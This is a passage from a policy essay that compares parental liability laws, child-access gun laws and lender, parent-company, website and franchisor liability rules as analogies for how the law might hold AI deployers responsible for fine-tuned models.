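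Another argument is that parents are in the best position to prevent the harm. Giliker compares them with employers, who can give orders and monitor how people carry them out, and who are strictly liable for their employees' wrongs. McIvor thinks English law encourages irresponsibility by requiring so little of parents. French legislators also hoped the 2025 law would make parents exercise more authority. Liability could compensate victims even if it didn't change how parents behave.

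Pütz thinks the older law greatly exaggerated parents' control. Young children often cause harm suddenly, through clumsiness or inexperience, and friends, school and the media also influence them. The new Belgian rule suits this view better because it makes parents liable without implying that they raised their child badly. A French law course from UNJF, an online provider of legal teaching, mentions other justifications that do not rely on control, including solidarity within the household and the idea that parents should guarantee others against the risks their children create.

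Control is also the reason for the age limits. The Belgian drafters argued that parents have much less influence over children of 16 or more, who are more mature and can sign employment contracts and make wills. Belgian and Dutch parents therefore become less liable as their children grow more independent. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots did the opposite, making the trainer more responsible as the robot became more autonomous. The Belgian reasoning implies that a deployer should be less liable as it loses control of a model, but the argument is weaker for models than for teenagers because a deployer can usually withdraw a model it no longer controls.

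### What family insurance changes

In much of Europe, the parents' insurer pays. French home insurance usually includes liability cover for the family, and the insurer must pay however serious the child's wrongdoing was. Scattolin therefore advises victims to sue the parents. If they sue only the child, there is a small risk that the insurer will refuse to pay because the child meant to cause the damage.

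If families are insured, strict liability mainly changes how many victims the insurer pays. Suppose 1,000 families have insurance and their children cause ten accidents a year, each costing €1,000. Under strict liability, the insurer pays €10,000, or €10 per family. If the rule instead excuses parents who prove they supervised carefully, and they do so in half the cases, the insurer pays €5,000, or €5 per family, and five victims receive nothing. Careful and careless parents pay the same premium under either rule, just as careful and careless deployers do when an insurer cannot verify their monitoring. Strict liability therefore gives insured parents little extra financial reason to supervise.

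Insurance can also increase what someone owes. Belgian judges may reduce the damages a child of 12 or over has to pay, but not below the amount that insurance covers.

The Belgian drafters estimated that more than 80% of households had family liability insurance. For the rest, strict liability can be a serious financial burden, and a victim may still go unpaid. The drafters therefore wanted to make insurance compulsory, but the legislature dropped the proposal after insurers warned that premiums would rise and that the requirement would be hard to enforce. It did bar insurers from refusing to pay victims because a minor acted deliberately or with gross fault. American home insurance commonly excludes deliberate harm, which is the main subject of the capped statutes, so parents there may have to pay the damages themselves.

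France has tried to make some parents pay personally again. Its 2025 law lets an insurer that has compensated a victim reclaim up to €7,500 from a parent convicted of seriously neglecting parental duties, if the neglect is connected to the harm. Scattolin doubts this will have much effect, because juvenile crime has many causes and a direct link to the parent's neglect will be hard to prove. Insurers may also choose not to claim, and some families have little money.

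The structure of the French law is still useful for AI. The victim receives full compensation whether or not the parent was careless, and only a seriously neglectful parent has to repay the insurer. Unlike the lower penalties that Arlen and Kraakman proposed, a similar rule for deployers could reward monitoring without reducing an injured patient's damages. The insurer would have to be able to reclaim enough to matter to a company, and neglect would have to be easier to prove than in France.

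### The rules side by side

| Country and child's age | Standard for parents | How parents escape | Who else may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, under 18 | Strict liability | Force majeure, the victim's fault, or official placement of the child with a third party | The child |
| Belgium, under 16 | Strict liability | An outside cause, such as force majeure or the act of the victim or a third party | The child from age 12; a school or institution that cannot prove proper supervision |
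| Belgium, 16–17 | Presumed fault | Proof that no fault of theirs caused the harm | The child; a school or institution that cannot prove proper supervision |
| Netherlands, under 14 | Strict liability for the child's actions | Careful supervision is no defence | Not the child |
| Netherlands, 14–15 | Presumed fault | Proof that they cannot be blamed for failing to prevent the act | The child |
| Netherlands, 16–17 | Ordinary negligence | The victim must prove negligence | The child |
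| Germany, under 18 | Presumed fault in supervision | Proof of adequate supervision, or that the harm would have happened anyway | The child from age 7, if mature enough; anyone who took over supervision by contract |
| England, under 18 | Ordinary negligence | The victim must prove negligence | The child, judged against a reasonable child |
| United States, usually under 18 | Ordinary negligence, plus capped liability in most states, usually for deliberate harm | The victim must prove negligence; careful supervision is generally no defence under the capped statutes | The child |

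## What parental liability has done to supervision, and how far the comparison reaches

Sweden has come closest to testing whether strict liability makes parents supervise better than fault-based liability does. Until 2010, Swedish parents normally paid for damage their child caused only if they had been negligent. In September 2010 they also became strictly liable for damage their child caused by committing a crime. The older duty to supervise stayed in place, as Olsson (2015) notes in *Vårdnadshavares strikta skadeståndsansvar*. Holmesson (2012), in *En borgerlig älsklingstanke*, calls the purpose of the change unusual. Swedish legislators wanted to reduce youth crime, whereas the case for strict liability in France, Belgium and the Netherlands was mainly about compensating victims.

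The Swedish government asked Brå, the National Council for Crime Prevention, to evaluate its parental liability reform. The resulting report, *Parental liability to pay damages for children's criminal offences* (Beutgen, Bogestam and colleagues, 2018), concluded that the reform was unlikely to have prevented crime. The rule had proved hard to apply, and it had negative effects on parents, the criminal justice system and even the injured parties. Discontinuing the liability was the first of two options Brå identified.

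The reform's failure to reduce teenage crime is discouraging for anyone who expects strict liability alone to improve supervision, but crime is an indirect measure of supervision. Parents may have ignored the rule and supervised as before, in which case deployers might do the same. Or parents may have supervised more and their teenagers offended anyway, in which case the result matters less for a hospital, which can retrain a model that leaves out drugs or switch it off. Belgium's move from presumed fault to strict liability may eventually provide a second test, but it dates only from January 2025.

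### Untested laws in the United States

Every American state has at least one law that holds parents responsible for what their children do. *The Historical, Jurisprudential, and Empirical Wisdom of Parental Responsibility Laws* (Brank and Scott, 2012) divides these laws into three types. Civil liability statutes, most of which cap damages, let the victim sue the parents. Laws against contributing to a minor's delinquency are criminal, and apply only to adults who did something blameworthy. Parental involvement laws allow courts to order parents to attend hearings, take parenting classes, do community service or pay fines, and parents generally have no defence.

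Brank and Scott found no sound, wide-ranging research on whether any of these laws work. An Ohio appeal court ran into the same gap in 2008. It noted that the data allowed no firm conclusion, and fell back on a city's own claim that its ordinance reduced juvenile crime. (The court struck the ordinance down anyway, because it conflicted with state law.)

The developmental psychologist Colleen Sbeglia, who led a more recent review, told Knowable Magazine that the team had planned to survey research on the effects of these laws, then realised there was not much to write about. County records make it hard to know how often anyone brings such a case. Definitions also vary. San Francisco once defined truancy only as "excessive absenteeism" and later as missing more than 10% of school days. Because all 50 states have laws on property damage and truancy, researchers cannot compare states that have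 them with states that don't.

Sbeglia notes that research links closer monitoring by parents to less delinquency, but that nobody has shown that these laws make parents monitor more closely. Supporters of the laws tend to conflate the two claims.

Penalties for parents could even backfire. Sbeglia gives the example of a single mother with several jobs whose son has been skipping school. A fine of several hundred dollars may force her to take extra shifts, leaving her less time to watch him. The fine may also damage their relationship. A study that followed 317 mothers and their recently arrested sons for two and a half years found less reoffending where the relationship was good. Each step is plausible, but as Sbeglia says, there is little research on whether the penalties do backfire.

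A small clinic that runs an AI model could face a similar problem. If one claim uses up its testing budget, the clinic will supervise the model less the following year. A large hospital or software company can pay a moderate claim and still fund monitoring, so the argument does not extend to most of the organisations that now train models further.

Some of these laws also treat the child's behaviour as proof of bad parenting. In Orange County, California, police arrested a mother under a strict truancy law because her child had missed too many school days. The child had sickle cell anaemia and had missed school for medical appointments. In Davenport, Iowa, an ordinance presumed that parents had failed to exercise reasonable control once their child had been in trouble twice. One mother it applied to had tried various ways to control her teenage son, who was 6 feet 2 inches tall, weighed 200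 pounds and was stronger than she was. Iowa's Supreme Court struck down the presumption in 2010 because delinquency has many causes and experts disagree about them.

Brank and Scott propose a randomised experiment to get better evidence. Jacksonville, Florida, allows a $100 fine for parents whose child breaks the curfew, with a parenting class or community service as alternatives. A court could assign parents at random to one of the three, or to no penalty, and see whose children got into trouble again. This would be a real improvement, but it would test only how a penalty affects parents who have already received one. It would leave out people who take care so that they never have to pay, and most of the hoped-for benefit of liability comes from them.

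Legislators have passed parental liability laws without waiting for results. Seattle's Child reports that Louisiana can imprison parents for up to ten years when a child under 17 is involved in a violent felony, and that New Jersey recently made parents liable if their child incites a public brawl that damages property.

### Laws on children's access to guns

The evidence is much better for one narrow parental duty, keeping guns away from children. Florida passed the first child access prevention law in 1989, and another 24 states followed by 2000. By January 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had one, according to *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide* (MacAllister, Miller and Swanson, 2025). States adopted the laws at different times and some never did, so researchers can compare states with and without them. Deaths are also easier to count than delinquency,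 because death certificates record them.

Azad, Monuteaux and colleagues (2020), in *Child Access Prevention Firearm Laws and Firearm Fatalities Among Children*, studied the 13,967 firearm deaths of American children under 15 between 1991 and 2016. They compared death rates in states with and without each type of child access prevention law, adjusting for other gun laws, gun ownership, crime, imprisonment, police numbers and population density. Negligence laws, which cover unsafe storage, were associated with 13% fewer firearm deaths. Recklessness laws, which cover only adults who hand a child a gun, were not associated with a change.

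| Type of law | What makes the adult liable | All firearm deaths | Accidental firearm deaths | Deaths from other causes of injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | Giving a gun to a child, who then uses it or injures someone | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Negligence, child uses | Unsafe storage, if a child gets the gun and uses it | 9% fewer | No clear change | 5% fewer |
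| Negligence, child gains access | Unsafe storage, if a child gets the gun | 13% fewer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Negligence, child could gain access | Unsafe storage, even if no child touches the gun | 28% fewer | 59% fewer | 15% fewer |

Stricter laws go with fewer deaths, which looks like a dose-response pattern. But the estimate of 28% is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 48%. The last column shows that states with the strictest laws also had 15% fewer child deaths from other causes, which a gun storage law should not affect. Those states were probably becoming safer for children for reasons that the adjustments did not capture.

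A rough correction is to assume that the same unknown influences lowered firearm deaths and non-firearm deaths by the same proportion. Dividing 0.72 (28% fewer firearm deaths) by 0.85 (15% fewer non-firearm deaths) gives about 0.85, which cuts the reduction in firearm deaths from 28% to about 15%. For accidents, where non-firearm deaths fell by 14%, the same correction cuts the reduction only from 59% to about 52%. The result for accidents is therefore much more robust than the overall figure, although coroners often misclassify accidental shootings.

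MacAllister and colleagues applied this method formally to suicide. An earlier study had associated safe-storage laws with 13% fewer firearm suicides among adolescents, 9% fewer adolescent suicides by other means, and 6% fewer firearm suicides among adults, most of whom own the gun and can open the lock. If the fall in adolescent suicides by other means reflects some hidden influence, the laws' own effect on adolescent firearm suicide shrinks to 5%. If the fall among adults is the better measure of that influence, the effect shrinks to 8%. Both estimates are consistent with no effect. The adult comparison may correct too much, since some adults live with a gun that someone else locks up. Still, another estimate that MacAllister and colleagues cite is that the laws prevented 1,075 firearm suicides and 805 suicides by other means over six years, and it is hard to believe that gun-storage rules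 prevented so many suicides that didn't involve guns.

Suicides and accidents mostly harm the child, whereas parental liability mainly covers harm to others. *Child Access Prevention Laws and Juvenile Firearm-Related Homicides* (Anderson, Sabia and Tekin, 2018) examines a closer case. It uses FBI records from 1985 to 2013 and finds that the laws were associated with 19% fewer firearm homicides committed by juveniles.

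RAND, a research organisation that spent a decade reviewing studies of gun policy, is more confident about the effects of child-access laws than about those of almost any other gun policy. The fifth and last scheduled edition of its review covers 207 studies and 18 types of policy (RAND, 2026). *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review gives its highest rating to the evidence that child-access laws reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among young people, and finds the clearest effects for laws on negligent storage.

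This high rating doesn't necessarily conflict with the doubts about suicide, because it reflects confidence that an effect exists and gives little information about its size. MacAllister and colleagues point out that the studies in RAND's 2024 edition estimated reductions ranging from 10% to 76%. None of those studies explicitly used the kind of check that shrank the suicide estimate. For people of all ages, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated a 6% fall in firearm deaths five or more years after a law took effect, with a likely range of 2% to 9%.

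### Whether owners lock up their guns

A storage law can prevent deaths only if people store their guns differently or own fewer of them. Surveys of storage habits support these laws less strongly than the death statistics do.

*Child Access Prevention Laws and Firearm Storage* (2022) used a national survey of gun owners from the summer of 2019. After adjusting for other differences, it found that owners in states with negligent-storage laws were no more likely to lock their guns than owners elsewhere. Most owners did not know whether their state had such a law. The study concludes that if the effect on storage is this small, earlier research has overstated how many lives the laws save.

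Two studies are more favourable. Lu and Berg (2026), in *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage practices among households with children*, studied a much larger sample, 26,466 gun owners who lived with children in 24 states. In states with a law, 7.0% of these households kept a gun both loaded and unlocked, compared with 11.8% in states without one. The difference was larger in states whose other gun laws were weak. Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues (2026), in *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US*, surveyed 2,264 owners and found that, after adjustment, only the most stringent laws were associated with safer storage. When they grouped counties by social vulnerability, the laws made a difference only in the least vulnerable group.

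The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. The 2022 study counted any unlocked gun, while the later ones counted only guns that were both unlocked and loaded. Those are more dangerous, and a worried parent would presumably deal with them first. All three studies compare different states at one time, because nobody tracked the same households before and after a law. Careful owners may be more common in states that pass such laws.

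The surveys have another weakness, which matters more for AI. They cover only gun owners, so they miss anyone who gave up a gun or never bought one. In Lu and Berg's states without a law, 118 of every 1,000 gun-owning households with children keep a gun loaded and unlocked. If 48 of those 118 locked their guns, the share would fall to 7.0%. If 52 of them got rid of their guns instead, 66 of the remaining 948 households would still keep a gun loaded and unlocked, which is also 7.0%.

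The same uncertainty affects RAND's findings. Rosanna Smart, who led its review, said in KUNC's *Rigorous research on gun policies still in short supply* (2020) that the laws may encourage adults to lock their guns away or may dissuade some people from buying them, and that RAND had not looked into which. Either response would reduce gun deaths, but the distinction is central for further training, because the benefits of a customised model are lost if the deployer gives it up.

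Azad and colleagues adjusted for gun ownership in each state, which should remove much of any effect that came from people having fewer guns. They still found an association, which slightly favours locking as the explanation. But they estimated ownership indirectly, from hunting licences and the share of suicides that involved a gun.

### Why a narrow duty may work better

Child-access laws have more evidence behind them than general parental liability, perhaps because of the precaution they require. Locking a gun takes little effort and no continuing attention, and a police officer can check whether it was done. Supervising a teenager takes years of effort that nobody can easily verify. Arlen and Kraakman made a similar distinction for monitoring in companies.

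Some of the results fit this explanation. Recklessness laws, which require no routine precaution, were not associated with a fall in deaths. The strictest storage laws were associated with the largest fall in accidental deaths, which a lock should prevent most reliably. Adolescents are harder to keep away from guns. MacAllister and colleagues cite a study in which nearly a quarter of American adolescents in homes where every gun was locked said they could get to a loaded one within five minutes.

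Other results do not fit the idea that these laws work by getting owners to lock up their guns. Under negligence laws as a whole, homicides of children fell by 15%, slightly more than accidents did, although many killers of children are presumably adults with their own guns. And if most owners do not know about the law, it can hardly be changing how they store their guns, unless doctors, gun shops or neighbours pass on the advice to lock them up without mentioning the law.

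Curfews are another test, because it is easy to check whether a child is at home at midnight. A BridgeDetroit article on Detroit's fines for parents whose children break curfew cites a systematic review which suggests that youth curfews have no effect on crime. That result concerns curfews in general and does not isolate the effect of the fines, but it does suggest that an easily checked rule is not enough by itself. A parent can lock a gun without help, but needs the teenager's cooperation to enforce a curfew.

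Child-access laws and general parental liability laws may also work equally well or badly, with the effects of child-access laws simply easier to see. Deaths are easy to count, and researchers can make comparisons with the 15 states that still had no child-access law in 2025. Every state has some general parental liability, and recorded delinquency depends on who gets caught. Sweden's disappointing result supports the idea that broad duties do little, but it comes from one country and concerns a different kind of harm. The precaution probably explains some of the difference, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other factors.

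If the explanation is right, the wording of a deployer's duties matters as much as whether the deployer is liable. For the hospital that drafts discharge notes, the closest equivalent to a lock is software that checks each draft against the patient's list of prescribed drugs and holds back any note that omits one. The software costs little once installed, and an inspector can confirm that it is running. Requiring doctors to read every draft attentively is more like requiring parents to supervise a teenager, because it takes continual effort and is hard to verify.

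Unlike ordinary liability, the strictest gun laws also punish unsafe storage even if no child ever touches the gun. A civil negligence claim requires an injured victim, and a patient who never learns that a model wrote the note will not sue. A penalty for running a customised model without the required check could be imposed without tracing any injury, but someone would have to inspect for violations, which is easier in a hospital than in a private home. The gun studies are therefore better evidence for safety duties backed by penalties than for liability to pay damages, whether strict or fault-based.

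### Where a model is unlike a child

Shavell's analysis of strict liability depends on its effect on both how much care people take and how much of an activity they do, but for parents the amount of activity is more or less fixed once the child is born. A firm can decline to train a model, or quickly go back to the base model. Even a perfect study of French and Belgian families therefore could not show whether strict liability makes deployers withdraw. Gun owners are a better comparison here because they can sell their guns, but as Smart's remark shows, researchers have not measured how many do.

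Some parents can partly avoid liability by leaving more of the supervision to someone else. In a 2005 Michigan case, the state ordered parents to pay more than $700,000 after their son vandalised his high school and set several fires there. The court accepted the order because the statute applied only to parents who had supervisory responsibility for the child at the time. Such a rule is fair to a parent who was not in charge, but it also makes being in charge more expensive. It is unclear whether any parent has ever taken less custody for that reason, and most would care far more about custody than about liability.

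Such feelings also limit what liability can add. A parent who doesn't want a child to shoot someone or be shot already has a better reason to lock up a gun than any fine provides. Firms care about their customers and reputations, but they also budget for legal claims and employ people to read new laws. Most gun owners in the 2019 survey didn't know their state's law, whereas a hospital's lawyers would. Liability should therefore change deployers' behaviour more than parents', in whichever direction the rule pushes them, so a badly designed transfer rule could do harm even though the effects on families have been weak.

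Deployers can also find out much more about what they are supervising than parents can. Azad and colleagues describe a study in which 73% of children under ten knew where their parents kept their guns, while only 34% of parents thought so. More than a third of the children had handled the guns, and only 14% of the parents were aware of it. Unlike a parent, a hospital can test a copy of what it supervises on a large number of cases. If its model leaves a drug out of two notes in every hundred, a sample of 300 drafts should contain about six such notes. The hospital can also restore last month's version while it works out what went wrong.

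The ability to copy a model also weakens the objection that defeated the Davenport ordinance. Iowa's court would not infer bad parenting from a teenager's offences because too many other things might have caused them. Hacker and Holweg suggest comparing a further-trained model with its base version, which can show whether the further training introduced the error. A presumption of fault after repeated failures is therefore easier to justify for a deployer than for a parent, provided the deployer kept the earlier version. It is harder to justify for a model that retrains itself every night from doctors' corrections, because the influences on it are nearly as mixed as those on a teenager.

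People may not want to know more about a risk, because records of what they knew can be used against them. Michigan prosecutors had text messages and records of ignored calls when they won convictions of Ethan Crumbley's parents for involuntary manslaughter, after he killed four people at his school. Sbeglia thinks this documentation helped them win. Most parents leave no such records, so parental liability seldom raises the question of whether to keep them. Deployers face that question every day, and a log of omitted drugs that nobody acted on would be much the same kind of evidence as the ignored calls.

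Parents' liability also shrinks or ends as their children become able to answer for themselves, and the public seems to agree that it should. In three studies by Brank and others, people held parents less responsible the older the child was. A model does not become able to pay damages as it ages, so if a deployer's liability is to end, the law has to specify some other event, such as withdrawing the model or handing it to another operator who tests it and takes it over.

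The comparison is weakest on the developer's role. A developer may be able to correct a model that thousands of deployers use, but no one supplied the child to the parents and kept the ability to make it safer. Guns do have manufacturers, and their history shows that a rule that takes effect when someone offers a safer product can provoke opposition to that product. In 2002 New Jersey passed a law that would require guns that only their owner can fire, once such guns were on the market. In 2014 a Maryland dealer planned to sell one but dropped the plan after gun-rights groups objected, partly because they feared the sale would trigger the New Jersey requirement.

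## Other fields where involvement brought liability

Parents can rarely give up the activity that makes them liable, but a bank can refuse a loan and a website can close a forum. US law has at times made banks, parent companies, websites and franchisors responsible for harm that another party caused, because they supervised that party or could have. Courts and legislators later changed several of these rules, so researchers can compare how companies behaved before and after.

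### Banks and polluted property

Under the Superfund law of 1980, the owners and operators of a contaminated site are strictly and jointly liable for cleaning it up, even for waste dumped before 1980. A lender that takes a factory as security has a legal interest in the property. Congress therefore exempted lenders that did not participate in the factory's management, but it did not define participation.

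An influential early ruling was lenient towards lenders. In *Lenders and environmental policies*, Erdevig (1991) describes a 1985 case in which a court held that a bank lost the exemption only if it took part in a borrower's day-to-day operations. The bank could monitor the site and give financial advice without losing it.

The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990), a federal appeal ruling that bound courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, was much stricter. Fleet Factors, a finance company, had lent money to a cloth printer in Georgia and taken its factory and equipment as security. According to the government, after the printer stopped production, Fleet decided when to lay off staff, set the prices of leftover stock and controlled access to the site. In 1984 inspectors found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos there. The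 government spent nearly $400,000 dealing with them.

The judges held that a lender was liable if it was involved deeply enough in a borrower's finances to suggest that it could influence how the borrower handled waste, whether or not it had used that influence. They said that lenders could still monitor any part of a borrower's business, and expected them to monitor more. They called critics' concern that lenders would instead avoid getting involved in waste problems "unfounded".

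Fleet's lawyer had warned the judges that a lender that mended a hole in a factory's roof might become responsible for any asbestos it disturbed and for everything else in the building. A hospital that retrains a model to stop it omitting drugs could be in the same position under a transfer rule with a low threshold.

Another federal appeal court ruled soon afterwards that a lender was liable only if it actually took part in management. The rule therefore depended on where the factory was, and Erdevig reports that lenders were unsure whether monitoring a plant, or requiring it to obey environmental law, counted as management. The government put the average clean-up cost at $25 million. If a loan earns a bank $50,000, a 0.2% chance of paying that bill is enough to cancel the expected profit.

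Healy's *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability* reports that 63% of respondents to an American Bankers Association survey had rejected loan applications because they feared liability for hazardous waste. More than 275 institutions had abandoned property they held as security rather than foreclose on it. American Banker's *Environmental Risk Real to Mortgage Banks* reports that 40% of 30 large mortgage banking firms surveyed had backed out of deals at the last moment because they feared the same liability.

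The surveys probably overstate the retreat. The bankers' association was lobbying for protection at the time, and the survey of mortgage banks came from a company that sold environmental insurance. The 63% is a share of lenders, not loans, so a bank that turned away one petrol station counts as much as a bank that stopped lending to them altogether.

Other lenders supervised more. American Banker's *Environmental risk awareness rises, poll shows* reports that 26% of banks' real estate lending divisions employed an environmental risk manager, up from 8% a year earlier. Liability may not be the only reason, since the Federal Reserve told its examiners in 1991 to check that banks had safeguards against environmental liability, and some banks may have hired these managers to satisfy their regulator. The surveys are compatible if banks dropped some borrowers and watched the rest more closely.

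### What happened when banks were safe again

Congress settled the matter in 1996 by amending Superfund. *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries* (Buzbee, 1996) calls these the first significant amendments to the law in a decade. A lender could now inspect and monitor a borrower's plant, write environmental conditions into the loan, give advice and demand a clean-up without becoming liable. It was liable only if it took over decisions about environmental compliance or ran the plant as a manager would, and having the unused power to do so was no longer enough.

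Borrowers' conduct got worse after 1996, when it should have improved if fear of liability had been keeping banks from supervising them. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) compared 250 plants in the Eleventh Circuit, where the law had changed most, with about 3,150 plants elsewhere between 1992 and 1999. On-site pollution of the sort Superfund covers rose by about 13% at the Eleventh Circuit plants relative to the others. The chance that a plant broke hazardous-waste rules in a given year rose by 2.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 11.9% for the whole sample. Production did not change, so higher output does not explain the increase in pollution.

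Bellon checked air pollution, which Superfund does not cover, and found that it stayed the same. Twelve measures of the states' taxes, economies and public finances also showed no unusual change. The pollution that Superfund does cover rose most at firms that were heavily in debt or close to bankruptcy, where lenders have the most influence and the most to fear.

The study's main weakness is that all the affected plants were in one part of the country. If something else raised southeastern factories' ground pollution but not their air pollution after 1996, Bellon's method would attribute that increase to the new law. The size of the effect is also uncertain, although both versions of the paper find that plants did less to reduce pollution. The 2021 version reports a 36.6% fall in pollution-reducing changes to production processes, whereas the later *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026) reports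 a 14.7% fall in investment in abatement technology.

The 2026 version also suggests how banks had been influencing borrowers without managing them. Lenders at greater risk of liability offered less favourable terms, which gave firms a financial reason to clean up. They may also have monitored borrowers by making shorter loans, which came up for renewal sooner. The judges in Fleet Factors had predicted something very similar.

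They may still have been wrong about withdrawal, because Bellon's data on plants do not show how many loans banks refused. If a dry cleaner closed because it could not borrow, pollution would also fall, but the pollution figures do not include the loss of the business.

The result complicates the case for simply protecting companies that monitor. When the 1996 law removed the penalty for monitoring, it also removed much of the liability that had made monitoring worthwhile. A safe harbour for AI deployers could have the same flaw if it protects them whether or not they monitor.

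### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

A parent company normally risks only the money it has put into a subsidiary. Suppose a subsidiary with assets of $10 million leaves a site that costs $43 million to clean up, which is about the average for sites on the government's priority list. The parent can let the subsidiary go bankrupt and leave others to pay the remaining $33 million.

Before 1998, whether a parent company was liable under Superfund for its subsidiary's pollution depended on the region. Some federal appeal courts held a parent liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary, and others only if it actually exercised control, for instance by taking part in daily business. Hopkins (1999) explains in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent could be liable for its general involvement in the business even if it had nothing to do with the pollution. The remaining courts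 made parents pay only if they had abused the corporate form, for example by using the subsidiary to commit fraud.

In the Bestfoods case, the Supreme Court rejected the two broader tests. Since then, a parent that has not abused the corporate form is liable only if it operates the polluting plant itself. It can appoint the subsidiary's directors, monitor its performance, approve its budget and set general policies without becoming liable for clean-up costs.

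Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, compared with plants in regions where the narrow rule already applied. The working paper of the same title (Akey and Appel 2020) covers 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. The emissions figure covers releases to the ground, such as waste in landfills, because Superfund clean-ups concentrate on those. Production and employment did not clearly change, but plants made 15% to 17% fewer changes to equipment and processes to reduce pollution.

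The rise of 5% to 9% is a share of the average logarithm of pounds plus one, so it can't be read as a percentage increase in pounds of waste. Akey and Appel used this logarithm because plants reported no ground emissions for nearly 85% of the chemicals in the data. The evidence that emissions rose is stronger than the evidence for how much they rose. Plants with no parent company showed no increase, although they were in the same regions, and neither air nor water pollution clearly changed. The increase came from financially weaker subsidiaries, which makes sense because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

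The study did not measure how often parents inspected plants or questioned their managers, so it cannot show whether liability had led them to supervise more. The nearest measure is a category of improvements to operating practices, which includes better record-keeping and maintenance schedules, and these did not clearly change. Spending on the production process fell, but a parent might have approved that spending because it was watching closely, or only because it controlled the budget and knew it might have to pay for a clean-up.

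The study also partly tests whether it matters that involvement triggers liability. Some courts held a parent liable if it had the power to control its subsidiary. A parent that owns most of a subsidiary always has that power, so it could not avoid liability in those courts by staying uninvolved. It could do so in courts that required actual control. If parents under the actual-control test had been keeping their distance to avoid liability, the Bestfoods ruling should have freed them to supervise, and emissions should have risen less than under the other test, or even fallen. In fact, emissions rose by similar amounts under both tests.

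Parent companies may have had little room to withdraw, since few owners would stop supervising a business whose profits they want. But they can put more legal distance between themselves and the pollution. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a study of chemical companies in which each additional layer of subsidiaries was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions. This is only an association, so companies may be adding layers to protect themselves from dirty operations they already have, or polluting more because the layers protect them.

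### Websites that removed offensive posts

In 1991 a federal court in New York ruled for CompuServe, an early online service, in a claim over a gossip newsletter that an outside company published on one of CompuServe's forums. CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before it appeared. The court treated CompuServe like a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows or has reason to know what the book contains.

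Its competitor Prodigy advertised itself as a family service. It had rules about what users could post, software that screened for offensive words and volunteers who could delete messages. In 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy's financial forum accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy. Users were posting about 60,000 messages a day, but in May 1995 a New York trial court held that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by controlling content, and could be liable for posts it had never read.

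Like the judges in Fleet Factors, the New York judge considered whether the ruling would make companies give up control. The judge replied that customers might pay extra for a moderated service, which would compensate the company for its greater exposure to liability. But for a service with 60,000 new messages a day, the cheapest response was to stop moderating.

No one knows whether services would have done this, because the ruling came from a single trial court and Congress overrode it within nine months. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in February 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. In their report, the legislators named the Prodigy decision as one they meant to overrule.

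In 1997 a federal appeals court extended the protection to services that had received a complaint and left the post up. The judges reasoned that if notice of a bad post created liability, a service that screened its forums would have notice more often and so be liable more often. Arlen had described the same problem in companies, where monitoring employees creates evidence against the company.

Large platforms now moderate on a vast scale, but this is weak evidence that Section 230 worked, because advertisers and users also want moderation and no comparable group of American websites stayed under the old rule. Section 230 also protects sites that remove nothing, so some legal scholars, including Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes, have proposed limiting it to services that take reasonable steps against illegal conduct.

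A clearer example of withdrawal came in 2018, when Congress removed part of the protection for sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Within days of the vote, Craigslist closed its personal ads in the United States, though most of their users had nothing to do with trafficking. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Liability depended on knowledge rather than moderation, so the example does not test the Prodigy rule, but it does show how quickly a company can drop an activity that brings in little money.

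### Franchisors and work platforms

Employment law comes closest to a rule about training. American tax authorities treat training workers in how to do a job as evidence that they are employees, and repeated training as stronger evidence. An employer owes payroll taxes and often overtime, and is usually liable for harm its employees cause in the course of their work. A business that wants its workers to count as independent contractors therefore has a reason not to train them.

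In a 2020 newspaper article, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, complained that the more benefits a company gives independent workers, the more they look like employees and the greater its legal risk. He was arguing for a legal change that would suit Uber, but the company's conduct in California is consistent with his complaint. In 2020, when a new state law made it harder to treat drivers as contractors, Uber let them set their own prices and see more information about a trip before accepting it. Voters exempted app-based drivers from the law that November, and Uber withdrew the price-setting feature the following year.

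Uber gave up some control over prices while having it was a legal risk, and took it back afterwards. Because this control was over prices, the episode is weak evidence about safety training or supervision.

Franchisors, which license their brand and methods to independent local businesses, have a similar problem. In 2014 California's highest court ruled on a claim against Domino's by a teenager who said a supervisor at one of its franchises had harassed her. The court found that Domino's was not liable because it did not control the hiring, supervision or discipline of the franchise's staff. The obvious lesson for a franchisor's lawyers was to leave those matters to franchisees, including training managers to prevent harassment.

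In 2015 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law on unions and collective bargaining, went further and ruled that a company could be a joint employer of another firm's workers through indirect control, or through a power it had reserved and never used. This was close to the Fleet Factors test. The International Franchise Association said that franchisors responded by giving local owners less help with training and staffing. The association was campaigning against the ruling, and its account relies heavily on franchise businesses' own reports. The Board adopted a narrower rule in 2020.

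Neither franchisors nor platforms withdrew completely. American trademark law requires a company that licenses its brand to control the quality of what customers buy, so a franchisor will specify how to cook a burger even if it avoids advising on how to treat staff. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, who studied Uber drivers, described how the company used passenger ratings and changing fares, rather than human supervisors, to direct them. Companies seem to give up the forms of involvement that courts look for and keep those that matter to the business. A deployer that replaced fine-tuning with long instructions would be doing the same.

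### How far the cases agree

| Field | Change in the rule | What companies then did | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank lending, 1990 | Liability for lenders able to influence a borrower's waste handling | Rejected some loans; hired more risk managers | Surveys by interested parties, with no comparison group |
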